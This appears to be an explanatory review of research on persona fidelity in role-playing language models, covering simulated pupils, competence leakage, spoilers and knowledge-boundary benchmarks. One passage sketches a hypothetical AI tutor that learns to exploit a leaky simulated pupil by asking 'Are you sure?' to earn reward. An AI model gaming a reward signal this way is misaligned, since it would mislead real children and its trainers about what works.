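# Persona Fidelity in Role-Playing Language Models: Why Characters Know Too Much and How to Hold Them to Their Limits

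## Playing someone who knows less than you do

Persona fidelity is how closely a language model's behaviour matches the character it is asked to play, including what the character knows, what mistakes they make, how they talk, and how these change over time. The description of the character is called the persona. Models play historical figures, characters from novels and, increasingly, school pupils. A simulated student is a program that answers and talks as a particular learner would. This role is difficult for a language model because much of what defines a struggling pupil is what they cannot do, and the model usually can do those things.

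### How a language model comes to play a part

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of writing, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough books, encyclopedias and web pages, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including a page of worked subtraction.

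A model trained only to continue text may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. So developers train it further on sample conversations of the kind they want, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In another stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, people or another program score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, describes builders using the same stages to teach a model particular characters. Developers train general-purpose assistants to be helpful and accurate instead, as *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) points out, but playing a struggling pupil requires giving wrong answers.

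The easiest way to give a model a role is with a persona prompt, which is text that tells the model whom to play. It can be as short as "You are a mathematician", or it can run to a page of biography, sample dialogue and rules. Developers often put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A persona prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the same parameters that produce the pupil's replies would produce a correct lesson on subtraction under another prompt.

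In a pipeline, an ordinary program calls a language model (the backbone model) several times for each reply, perhaps once to decide what the pupil would answer, once to put that answer into a child's words and once to check the result. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a virtual mathematics classroom called MATHVC. MATHVC's controller compares each planned remark with a record of what the character has understood, and rejects or regenerates any remark that mentions a quantity missing from that record.

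### A pupil who cannot borrow

Suppose a pupil works out 182 − 125 and writes 63. The right answer is 57.

| Column | Standard method | This pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 is less than 5, so borrow: 12 − 5 = 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Tens | 8 has become 7: 7 − 2 = 5 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Hundreds | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Answer | 57 | 63 |

In every column, the pupil has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, whichever was on top, an error teachers have long seen. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists this rule as "Smaller-From-Larger" in a catalogue of subtraction errors drawn from several thousand pupils' tests. Brown and VanLehn call such a rule a bug. Saying that a pupil has a bug means predicting, over a whole test, which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. A slip, by contrast, is unintended and may not recur on the next problem.

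Brown and VanLehn also have an account of where the rule comes from. The pupil is following a subtraction procedure without the borrowing step. On 182 − 125, that procedure stalls in the ones column because 5 is larger than 2. Pupils seldom stop there; they patch the procedure and carry on. Swapping the two digits gives Smaller-From-Larger. Other patches give other bugs, such as writing a zero in the column where the procedure stalls, or abandoning the problem at that point, so that 833 − 262 comes out as 1.

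The pupil's correct answers are evidence too. The rule gives 61 for 186 − 125, which is right because no column needs borrowing. *Are Agents Ready to Teach* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching systems, includes a learner whose eight subtraction answers all follow from this rule. The two correct answers are for the only two problems that need no borrowing, a pattern that carelessness would be unlikely to produce. Trouble with zeros would not explain the pattern either, since three of the wrong answers come from problems with no zeros.

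A knowledge component is one small unit of knowledge or skill needed to solve a problem. In *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026), each component covers roughly what a single step takes. For 182 − 125, the components would include knowing the basic subtraction facts, working column by column, noticing that the top digit is too small, adding ten to it, and taking one from the next column. LearnLab's reference page *Knowledge component* also counts misconceptions as components. A misconception is a wrong rule that a learner applies systematically, so Smaller-From-Larger is one of this pupil's components. The page adds that a learner may act on a component without being able to put it into words.

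A knowledge state is an explicit record of what a character knows, half-knows, gets wrong and does not know at a given moment. Xu and colleagues give an example for Raphael, a simulated third-grader in a teacher exercise at the Educational Testing Service. Raphael has worked out 325 − 74 and got 351. According to the profile, Raphael has memorised the subtraction facts up to 20, can name the ones, tens and hundreds places, and can explain carrying in addition, but does not understand borrowing and cannot check a subtraction by adding. The profile also covers how Raphael responds to teaching. If a teacher gives directions for borrowing, Raphael follows them for the moment but goes back to the old method on the next problem.

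This is a more peculiar state of mind than being "bad at subtraction". Raphael knows that 12 − 5 is 7, which is the fact needed for the ones column of 182 − 125 after borrowing. The gap is in the borrowing step, which would let Raphael use that fact.

The knowledge boundary separates what the character may use from what only the model knows. Yuan and colleagues call it the epistemic boundary and include strategies and resources as well as concepts, so a character can break it by using a clever shortcut as well as by stating a forbidden fact. Competence leakage occurs when a character shows knowledge, skill or self-insight from outside the boundary. A simulated student must also show the knowledge the character does have. Raphael would be out of character if he got 12 − 5 wrong, so a model that makes mistakes at random has not solved the problem.

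### What simulated students are for

Teacher practice is the most obvious use. Trainees get few hours with real classes, and those classes may not include the kinds of pupil they most need to meet. In the Raphael exercise, the trainee's task is to draw out how Raphael is thinking, not to teach him the correct method. When a teacher offered a hint, the simulated Raphael replied that the mistake was probably subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. A faithful Raphael would have said that everything was going fine. The reply gave away the diagnosis the teacher was there to make, so there was nothing left to practise.

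Yuan and colleagues worry about slower damage. If a simulated pupil masters a hard idea after one simple hint, the trainee learns that simple hints work and takes that belief into a real classroom. They call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo". Their argument is theoretical, with no classroom data behind it, and how much the problem matters surely depends on the exercise. In GPTeach, a practice tool for university teaching assistants in programming, the simulated students sometimes solved coding problems too quickly. Yuan and colleagues say the tool was still useful because the assistants mainly practised handling anxious or defensive people.

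In learning by teaching, the human learner explains the material to a simulated partner who seems to need help. People work harder at material they expect to teach, which is known as the protégé effect. HypoCompass, another system that Yuan and colleagues review, gives novice programmers a simulated student with faulty code. Its designers let the simulated student write code but not suggest why the code fails, because that is the skill the human is there to practice. Without this restriction, the model would find the bug at once and the human would only watch. Students who used HypoCompass improved by 12% on debugging tests.

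The third use is training AI tutors, which can improve by trial and error. Simulated students can supply more trials than any school could. Suppose a tutor earns a reward whenever Raphael changes his answer from 63 to 57. If the simulation is faithful, almost nothing earns the reward, and the tutor has to learn what does. If it is leaky, "Are you sure?" may be enough, and training will produce a tutor that asks this even of children who are confident in their wrong answers. The case is hypothetical, but it follows from Yuan and colleagues' point that such a tutor's strategy depends more on how the pupil changes than on any single answer.

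Before test publishers put a question in an exam, they want to know how hard it is and whether its wrong options attract anyone, and trying it on real pupils costs money. A multiple-choice version of 182 − 125 might offer 63 to catch pupils who subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If every simulated test-taker picks the correct answer, 57, the question will wrongly seem trivial and the 63 option will wrongly seem useless. Yuan and colleagues cite a large study that compared off-the-shelf models with field-test results from real students. The models judged difficulty differently from humans and had trouble imitating weaker test-takers.

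### From learners made of rules to fluent experts

Researchers were building simulated students decades before language models, and the early ones had no surplus knowledge to hide. *Two Pseudo-Students* (VanLehn, 1990) describes Sierra, a program that learned subtraction lesson by lesson from the worked examples and exercises in two American textbooks, ignoring the explanations. Sierra had no knowledge of borrowing until it reached a lesson on it. VanLehn wanted to test lessons in simulation before they were taught, as engineers test designs before building them. He compared Sierra's errors with those of 1,147 young pupils and found that it reproduced between 52% and 85% of their bugs, depending on the counting method. The simulation also suggested a cause for many of the bugs, which appeared when the books or tests included problems that the lessons had not yet prepared students to solve.

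SimStudent, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned from a human teacher. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) describes how a person enters an equation such as 2x = 8 and SimStudent tries a step. The person marks the step right or wrong, or demonstrates one if SimStudent can't suggest any. From these examples, SimStudent builds if-then rules that specify which action to take, where on the page to look and when the rule applies. School pupils later taught SimStudent themselves in a learning-by-teaching program called APLUS. In one version, SimStudent asked "why" when pupils rejected a step, and those who gave fuller answers tended to learn more.

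Even here, too much knowledge made the imitation less realistic. Matsuda, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Model of How Learner Errors Arise from Weak Prior Knowledge*, trained two versions of SimStudent. The stronger version could recognise denominators and coefficients, while the weaker one could only pick out surface features, such as the first number in an expression. After seeing x/3 = 5 solved by multiplying by 3, the weaker version could conclude that it should multiply by whatever number is there. It might then multiply both sides of 4x = 2 by 4, as real beginners do. After 20 training problems, the stronger version scored 82% and the weaker one 66%. The weaker version made as many as 22 human-like errors on the 11 test problems, while the stronger one made hardly any. The researchers got a believable novice by removing the expert's concepts, which was easy because they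 had put them in by hand.

These systems were also held back because they had to be built by hand. Someone had to write down the skills and anticipate the errors for each subject, and *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) names this work as a main reason the approach did not spread to larger domains. Even with built-in limits, simulated learners sometimes made errors that no human makes, as *Toward a reflective SimStudent* (MacLellan, Matsuda and Koedinger) acknowledges. Sierra also could not hold a conversation.

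Language models can talk about almost any subject in almost any voice from a paragraph of instructions, but they lack the ignorance that some roles require. Nobody can remove the knowledge of borrowing in subtraction from a trained network the way Matsuda's group withheld the denominator. This conflict between a broadly capable model and a role that needs partial knowledge is called the "competence paradox". Being good at a subject also doesn't make a model good at reproducing the mistakes people make in it. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tested nine models, of modest size by current standards, on school mathematics. The models solved 66% of the problems, but when they were shown one worked mistake and asked what the same pupil would answer on a differently worded problem, they were right only 40% of the time. Three of the larger models were also given a description of the misconception,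 and they still produced the pupil's answer less than half the time.

Fictional and historical characters pose the same difficulty. The survey of role-playing systems by Chen and colleagues includes Socrates, engaged as a philosophy tutor. A model playing Socrates has learned from more than two thousand years of writing that Socrates never saw, and a model playing a detective in chapter three may well have the last chapter in its training text. No one can write out everything that Socrates knew, but Raphael's knowledge fits on a page, so anyone can work out by hand what Raphael should answer to 182 − 125. The correct answer for Raphael is the same forty turns into a conversation, when persona drift, a movement away from the part that nothing in the part explains, may have set in.

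## The ways a character can know too much

A teacher asked the simulated Raphael how many apples he would have left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's rule is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he should have answered 315. The model playing him answered 295, which is correct but requires borrowing. Xu and colleagues call it knowledge leakage when a model uses a fact or procedure that its character shouldn't know.

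A character can also have too much metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Raphael's diagnosis of his own mistake was a leak of this kind, and learning to borrow during the conversation would be another. The distinction can be subtle. Cecilia, a simulated first-grader in another exercise, does not attempt any sum of 21 or more. Her profile has her reply "That is too many" and rules out "I can only count to 20". Both replies fit Cecilia, but only the second requires her to know where her ability stops.

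A fictional or historical character at a given point in time should not know what happens later. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that plays Harry Potter in his fifth year at school and mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which takes place years later.

A character's language can also show too much knowledge, even when the character states no fact it shouldn't know. In interviews for *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina et al., 2025), teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders often complained that the pupils' language was too complex, and two mentioned the heavy use of formulas. A simulated pupil can have the right misconception and still explain it in textbook language. This form is the hardest to score because no profile can list every phrase a sixth-grader might use.

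Leakage can occur even when a question has no correct answer. Companies use simulated consumers to rate products and other items, and some of those consumers should never have heard of the item. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired real items with invented ones that looked the same on the surface. A respondent who knows nothing about either should rate them alike. For favourable items, the ratings still differed, even when the prompt explicitly described the respondent as ignorant of the item. The test depends on how well the invented items match the real ones, and Lee and colleagues add that ratings from uninformed humans would be needed to show how a real population would behave.

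### Weak answers and false answers

The simulated Raphael can also know too little. When asked to take 70 from 120, he should say 150, because his rule gives that answer. In one conversation, he said "I don't know" instead. Xu and colleagues call this under-competence, the failure to show knowledge or reasoning that the profile gives the character.

The same method can make a character know too much or too little. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a model play students and compared its results with real students' records. On the science section of a Brazilian school-leaving exam, the real students got 39% of the questions right and the role-played ones about 82%. On third-grade mathematics questions from China, the real pupils got 83% right and the role-played ones about 50%. Both tests used the same backbone model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the scores depended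 mainly on the model and the prompt, and little on the student being played. Telling the model to make more mistakes would have helped with the Brazilian exam but made the role-played Chinese pupils even less realistic.

Ordinary hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, is a separate problem. *FURINA* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, distinguishes two kinds. With a well-known character, the model misstates facts that were in its training text, and with a newly invented one, it contradicts the description in the prompt. A first-year Harry Potter who says he belongs to Slytherin is wrong, because he is in Gryffindor. If he says he will marry Ginny, he is right, but he shouldn't know that yet. A fact-checker would catch the Slytherin mistake but accept the claim about Ginny. It would also reject Raphael's 315, which is the faithful answer.

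Research on fictional characters often groups these failures under "character hallucination", a term from the 2023 system Character-LLM. The label can cover a spoiler, a forgotten event or any other departure from the role, so a character hallucination score may be a poor measure of leakage.

### What went wrong in 130 conversations

The fullest count of leaks by type comes from Xu and colleagues, who studied 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, containing 3,339 pupil utterances. The conversations used three exercises, including Raphael's. In another, Cecilia adds six crayons and two crayons by drawing circles and counting on from the first number. She does not know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6, so given 2 + 6 she should start at two, and starting from six would be a leak. In the third, Caleb, a fifth-grader, has tested a white powder for five properties and concluded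 that it is baking soda. He thinks every test matters equally and can't see that fewer would have been enough.

Human annotators had already marked where the pupils departed from their profiles. Four language models, given the profile and the transcript, then sorted these violations by type. At least three of the four agreed on 78% of cases, and the researchers sorted the rest by hand. A human audited 30 of the cases on which the models had agreed and confirmed their classification in 93% of them.

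| Exercise | Pupil utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage, share of violations | Metacognition leakage, share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies for Adding (Cecilia) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction with Regrouping (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery Substance (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that violations are mostly over-competence. This is clearly true of Raphael and Caleb, but less so of Cecilia, because the two kinds of leakage together cover at most 44% of her violations and the rest were under-competence or something else. An older model, GPT-4o, played Cecilia, while GPT-5.3-chat played the other two, so the differences between rows may come from the model as much as from the subject. The figures also don't show that self-insight is easier to suppress than arithmetic, because Xu and colleagues did not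 control for what the teachers asked, and a teacher who only sets sums gives the pupil few chances to reflect on a mistake.

The shares also don't show how common leakage is, because Xu and colleagues chose all 130 transcripts for containing at least one violation. Dividing 488 violations by 3,339 utterances gives about 15%, but including conversations without violations would have lowered that figure.

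A study of another simulated pupil gives a rough idea of the usual rate. ETS, the Educational Testing Service, had 28 educators each hold one conversation with Neil, a simulated third-grader who thinks that a larger denominator always makes a larger fraction. Across all 28 transcripts, 93.3% of Neil's replies matched his profile. ETS was assessing its own product, and Neil's exercise was easier in one respect, because the teacher's job was to help him learn. The remaining replies, about one in fifteen, will also include some in which Neil knew too little rather than too much. If the misses fell at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 75% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster, which would mean that fewer conversations contain misses but those that do contain more of them.

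### Replaying the moments that failed

Xu and colleagues next tested whether the same moments would lead to leaks again. They took leaks from the Raphael and Caleb conversations and gave a model the teacher's line just before each one. The model always received the pupil's profile, but they used four different versions of the earlier conversation.

In the simplest version, the model received only the teacher's question, which another model reworded if it made no sense alone. In the second, the system prompt contained the whole earlier conversation as a block of text. The third replayed the conversation turn by turn, as though the model had written the pupil's lines. In the last, the model wrote the pupil's lines from the beginning, and a helper model adjusted the teacher's lines just enough to keep the conversation coherent.

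They ran every case three times on each of five configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat, and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to none and to high. Reasoning is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. A leak counted as recurring if the new reply broke the profile in any way, even if it didn't repeat the original mistake. These are the rates for GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both pupils.

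| What came before the teacher's line | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation, in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The single question gave the lowest rate in four of the five configurations. So a developer who tests a simulated pupil with separate questions will probably judge it more faithful than teachers will.

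But some of the gap in the table comes from how Xu and colleagues chose the cases, which were moments when GPT-5.3-chat had failed in the middle of a conversation. Restoring the conversation recreates the conditions of that failure, while removing it gives the model something closer to a fresh attempt. Most of the other configurations show a similar pattern, which is better evidence because the cases weren't chosen for those configurations' failures.

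More capable models generally leaked less, but more reasoning did not reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions and somewhat worse in conversations, though these differences are too small to rely on. Four models again judged the replies, this time knowing that the original reply had failed. People checked about 200 of the verdicts on which the models agreed, and reached the same verdict in 81% of cases.

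### What teachers notice

Most of these violations are identified by comparing a reply with a written profile. A teacher talking with the pupil has no profile to consult and notices other things.

Martynova and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had helped build MathDial, a collection of 2,861 tutoring conversations. For each conversation, GPT-3.5 produced a wrong solution to a word problem, then played a sixth-grader who believed it. Each teacher had held an average of 35 of these conversations, so they knew the simulated pupils' habits well.

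The simulated pupils were too wordy and too technical. One teacher remarked that real children would "talk to you in words". The simulated pupils' understanding sometimes made huge jumps, which left the teacher no intermediate stage to work with. They could also be too quick to drop a solution when the teacher disagreed, where a real pupil would often defend it. Eight teachers said that some of their own pupils give up or go quiet when stuck, and the simulated ones didn't; one teacher noted that none of them ever said "Forget it. I can't do it. I give up."

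Not all of this is leakage. The teachers' strongest criticism was that the pupils lacked real emotion, and a pupil can be unnaturally cheerful without knowing too much. Some apparent flaws were realistic. Two-thirds of the teachers noticed pupils losing track of the conversation, and just as many said that real children do this all the time. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the interviews are more useful as a list of things to check than as a description of current systems.

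The MathDial ratings give a reason to be careful with teachers' overall impressions. Teachers felt that 79% of the conversations were typical of a sixth-grader. Pupils got over their confusion in 83% of those conversations, but in only 43% of the ones that felt untypical. The stuck pupils may have seemed strange for other reasons, such as repeating themselves, a complaint in 51 of 377 written comments. But the pattern also means that a pupil who learned implausibly fast could easily have earned a good rating.

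Mikeska and Bhatia report in *Using digital teaching simulations powered by generative artificial intelligence* that nine out of ten teachers who chatted with Cecilia found her replies realistic. Some replies did match her profile, such as "No, I like to draw it" when she was asked whether she could use any strategy besides drawing. But the teachers were trying to find out what Cecilia understood, so they had little means of noticing when she understood more than her profile allowed.

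### Characters who have read the last chapter

A novel records what each character has lived through by any given page, so readers can check for themselves what a character should know. Ahn and colleagues used this in 2024 to build TimeChara, a benchmark of 10,895 questions put to 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each question is put to a character at a particular moment in the story.

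Some questions are about the future, such as one asking first-year Harry who his wife is. Others are about events the character wasn't there for. Ron was present when Harry received the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, but Hermione was not, so they should answer the same question about it differently. The benchmark also includes questions about things the character witnessed or should know by then, which catches models that avoid spoilers by having the character remember nothing. A few questions contain a false premise, such as one asking Harry how he came to be in Slytherin.

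The prompt named the moment in the story and told the model not to mention anything later. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 90% of those about events the character had witnessed, 74% of those about events the character had missed, and 46% of those about the future. Ahn and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step, giving it worked examples, and having it revise its own answers. None of these methods produced acceptable answers to more than 50% of the future questions. Supplying relevant passages from the books lowered the figure to 33.5%, because some of the passages came from later in the story.

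In their remedy, Narrative-Experts, the model that plays the character first works out which book and chapter the question refers to. If that point lies in the character's future, the program adds a note to the prompt saying so. Otherwise the model checks whether the character was present, and the program adds a note if the character was absent. The model then answers in character. GPT-4o's score on questions about the character's future rose from 46% to 94.5%.

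The checks required extra calls to the model for every reply, which took time and money. They were also sometimes wrong, so characters began to deny things they had seen, and GPT-4o's score on events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. Weaker models were worse at checking, and GPT-3.5 only rose from 29% to 47.5% on the future questions. The model that graded the answers gave slightly lower marks for personality to characters who said they didn't know, and Ahn and colleagues suspected that it favoured characters who talked freely. A developer who followed those marks would be training characters to reveal things they shouldn't know.

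All these models are long out of date, but the result is still informative. The same model supplied both the notes and the answers. GPT-4o could evidently place an event in the story when someone asked it directly, but failed to use that knowledge when speaking as Harry.

### Recognising a limit and crossing it anyway

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Each case has two parts, which the model answers in separate conversations. In one, a model playing Shakespeare answers yes or no when asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from a modern television drama. In the other, still as Shakespeare, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play chess. The correct answer is "I cannot answer that question", which is one of the five options.

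A model playing Shakespeare can fail a chess question about Beth Harmon in two ways. It may say that he knows her and answer, which shows that it hasn't recognised the limits of his knowledge, or it may say that he doesn't know her and answer anyway. Han and colleagues call the second failure the compliance gap. They also distinguish between questions about people or characters from outside the character's world and questions that ask historical characters about modern things, such as smartphones.

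| Model | Recognised the boundary, answered anyway | Did not recognise it, answered | Compliance gap, people from outside the character's world | Compliance gap, modern things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 8.9% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3% | 4.5% | 87.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 2.0% | 55.6% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 10.5% | 60.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 21.5% | 53.3% | 18.0% |
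| Qwen3 8B | 24.7% | 15.8% | 30.1% | 18.2% |

All six models more often crossed a boundary they had recognised than failed to recognise one. But the test may overstate how well they recognise boundaries. The correct reply to every recognition question is "No", so a model that always said no would seem perfectly aware of its character's limits.

The wording of the questions may also explain part of GPT-5.5's odd split between 87.8% and 4.5%. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. But in their published examples, the smartphone question asks Shakespeare what he usually does when his battery dies, while the chess question is about someone else and reads like a quiz. The instructions also ask for the correct answer as well as the one the character would give, which may well lead a model to treat the questions as a quiz.

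Crossing the boundary is not always leakage either. On questions about people from outside the character's world, GPT-4o recognised the boundary in 588 of 732 cases but chose the true answer in only 60 of those. It seldom declined to answer, so most of its failures were false answers, such as saying that the president of a local club taught Beth Harmon chess, which is closer to ordinary hallucination. GPT-5.5 leaked far more in the strict sense, choosing the true answer in 519 of 643 such cases. To check that these were not lucky guesses, Han and colleagues had the model play Beth Harmon and asked who had taught her. It passed in 510 of the 519 cases.

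The gap was around half of cases or more for characters from Spain and the English-speaking countries, and under 40% for those from Korea and Indonesia. The training data may contain more about the first group, which would leave models with more knowledge to suppress. Models differ widely within each region, and Han and colleagues treat the regional pattern as a broad tendency.

Han and colleagues also asked both questions in one conversation. With GPT-4o, the share of correct refusals about people from outside the character's world rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. If the result holds up, this remedy would be very easy to apply. But the result may only show that a model that has just said "No" tends to stay consistent with that answer, and Han and colleagues don't claim more than that.

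In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) found the same gap in free conversation, where there is no list of options to prompt an answer. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. This time the prompt contains the forbidden fact, along with a record of the languages the character knows. Each scene has a twin that names a different object and place, and Zhang subtracts mentions of the twin's details to correct for guessing.

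Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of the models answered correctly when asked separately whether the character could hear or understand the speech. The leaks changed what characters did as well as what they said. When Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search, switching the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 percentage points.

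The leading proprietary models did much better. Five of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed within 9 points of guessing in the main tests. About 99% of the time, they still passed on what the character was entitled to know, so they were not just refusing to talk. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was up to 36 points from guessing, but its gap fell from 26 points to 3 in the one condition Zhang retested with more reasoning.

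Whether a model leaked could depend on prompt details that have nothing to do with the character. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from zero to 62 points. Changing the system prompt, character sheet, layout and question together raised leakage from zero to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from almost zero to 13 in Sonnet, but barely affected the other four proprietary models. A character that passes a test in one prompt format may need retesting whenever the format changes.

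## Why a request for a novice produces an expert

The usual explanation for competence leakage is the competence paradox, which Yuan and colleagues named in January 2026. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. The model knows the right answer.
2. Telling it to play a weak pupil leaves that knowledge in place.
3. Its training as an assistant rewarded right answers.
4. A short persona doesn't say which wrong answer the pupil would give.

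Yuan and colleagues think the model gives the right answer mainly because of what it knows. Unlike a human novice, it has learned the expert's method and can't "unknow" it. They expect the method to shape even the model's deliberate mistakes, which can look like an expert's solution with an error added. *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on training models to play students, describes the paradox more in terms of habit, with the model's reasoning and helpfulness overriding the description of the pupil. Developers may have to remove the knowledge from the model if that is the obstacle, but a better prompt might be enough if the obstacle is habit.

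### A weak student who passes the exam

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the knowledge of 21 models, and how a persona affects it, using questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths sections of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models clearly had the knowledge. Of the third of medical questions that humans found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. In SAT maths, the figure was 32%.

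Li and colleagues then added a persona, such as "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency". Scores typically moved by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT maths, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better as a weak student on all four exams. Across the 84 model-exam pairs, the score fell in only 47 and rose in 35.

But the same prompt also told the model to answer the question step by step. Real weak students also try to get the answer right, but fail because they lack the ability. The prompt didn't ask the model to make mistakes on purpose, so the experiment shows that a one-line description has very little effect, but not what a fuller description could do.

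Jiang and colleagues tried fuller descriptions on the Brazilian school-leaving exam. They divided 7,200 real students into thirds by score and had one model play each of them.

| Who answered | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Model, asked to answer as a student | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Model, with written limits on knowledge and reasoning | 81% | 82% | 83% |
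| Model, with a profile and the student's record | 78% | 80% | 82% |

Even when given each student's own record, the model played the weakest students as if they were stronger than the strongest. It came much closer to the real scores when Jiang and colleagues had it predict what each student would do instead. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same two faults in simulated test-takers generally: their ability is at the wrong level, and they are too much alike.

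### One right answer and many wrong ones

Suppose the persona describes a pupil only as weak at subtraction, and the question is 182 − 125. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger writes 63. One who adds ten to the 2 but forgets to take it from the next column writes 67. One who puts a zero wherever the top digit is too small writes 60. All three fit the description, so the persona doesn't specify which of them the model should play.

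Always choosing the likeliest answer could be enough to make a model play an expert when asked for a novice. Suppose a model estimates that a weak pupil has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer, 57, a 25% chance of answering 63, a 20% chance of answering 67 and a 15% chance of answering 60. The pupil will probably be wrong, but 57 is still the likeliest single answer. If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it will play a perfect pupil, even though its estimates for weak pupils are quite reasonable. Developers often set models to stay close to the likeliest continuation.

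Models also seem to be poor at choosing the mistakes a novice would make. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play classes of American pupils answering 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a national assessment. Each simulated pupil had a grade and one of four skill levels. The most common wrong answer in the simulated class matched the most common wrong answer among real pupils on roughly 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model.

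They call this modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for a question with four options. But only three of those options are wrong, so choosing a wrong one at random would match a third of the time, or a quarter of the time on questions with five options. The worst of the models may have done no better than guessing.

### Why a novelist can write a fool

A novelist who knows who committed the murder can still write a detective who doesn't. A model trained to predict text should be able to do something similar. If a page of homework contains ten subtractions in which the student always took the smaller digit from the larger, regardless of which was on top, the best prediction for the eleventh is the same mistake. So knowledge alone doesn't make a model answer like an expert.

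The linguist Milička (2024) goes further in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, treating a language model as a simulator that can run many different characters. On this view, researchers who report that models "cannot" do something have shown only that they failed to find a character who can. This is a useful warning about the one-line personas above, but the view is very hard to refute because its supporters can blame any failure on the prompt. It therefore needs examples of models that do hold back knowledge their characters would lack.

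### Simulated children from one to six

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (March 2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 short conversations with a parent. In one scenario, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks the child where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard, but three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't yet separate what Maxi believes from what they know. In the other scenario, a candy box turns out to contain pencils, and the child has to say what a twin sister will expect to find in it.

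Milička and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. The simplest gave the child's age in a single line. Another had the model act as an expert on child development and explain how children come to understand other minds before it continued the conversation. The last opened with about 100 lines of real conversation with a child of the right age, without stating the age.

Older simulated children gave more right answers and spoke in longer, more complex sentences, as real children do. GPT-4 generally followed the real pattern of development more closely than GPT-3.5-turbo. Milička and colleagues judged the real transcripts the most effective prompt overall, but the best prompt depended on the model. GPT-4 did best when it first explained child development. With the transcripts, it was noticeably too accurate, and in the Maxi scenario it often gave the right answer even when playing a one-year-old.

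Some of the published replies show how a convincing manner can hide knowledge the character shouldn't have. One simulated one-year-old, asked where Maxi would look, said "Cup-cup! Choco!" Milička and colleagues rightly quote this as a good imitation of a toddler's speech, but it is also the right answer, and a one-year-old is about three years too young to give it. A simulated two-year-old also gave the right answer, "Cupboard!", but the model added a note explaining it as the typical mistake of a child too young to understand that Maxi doesn't know about the move.

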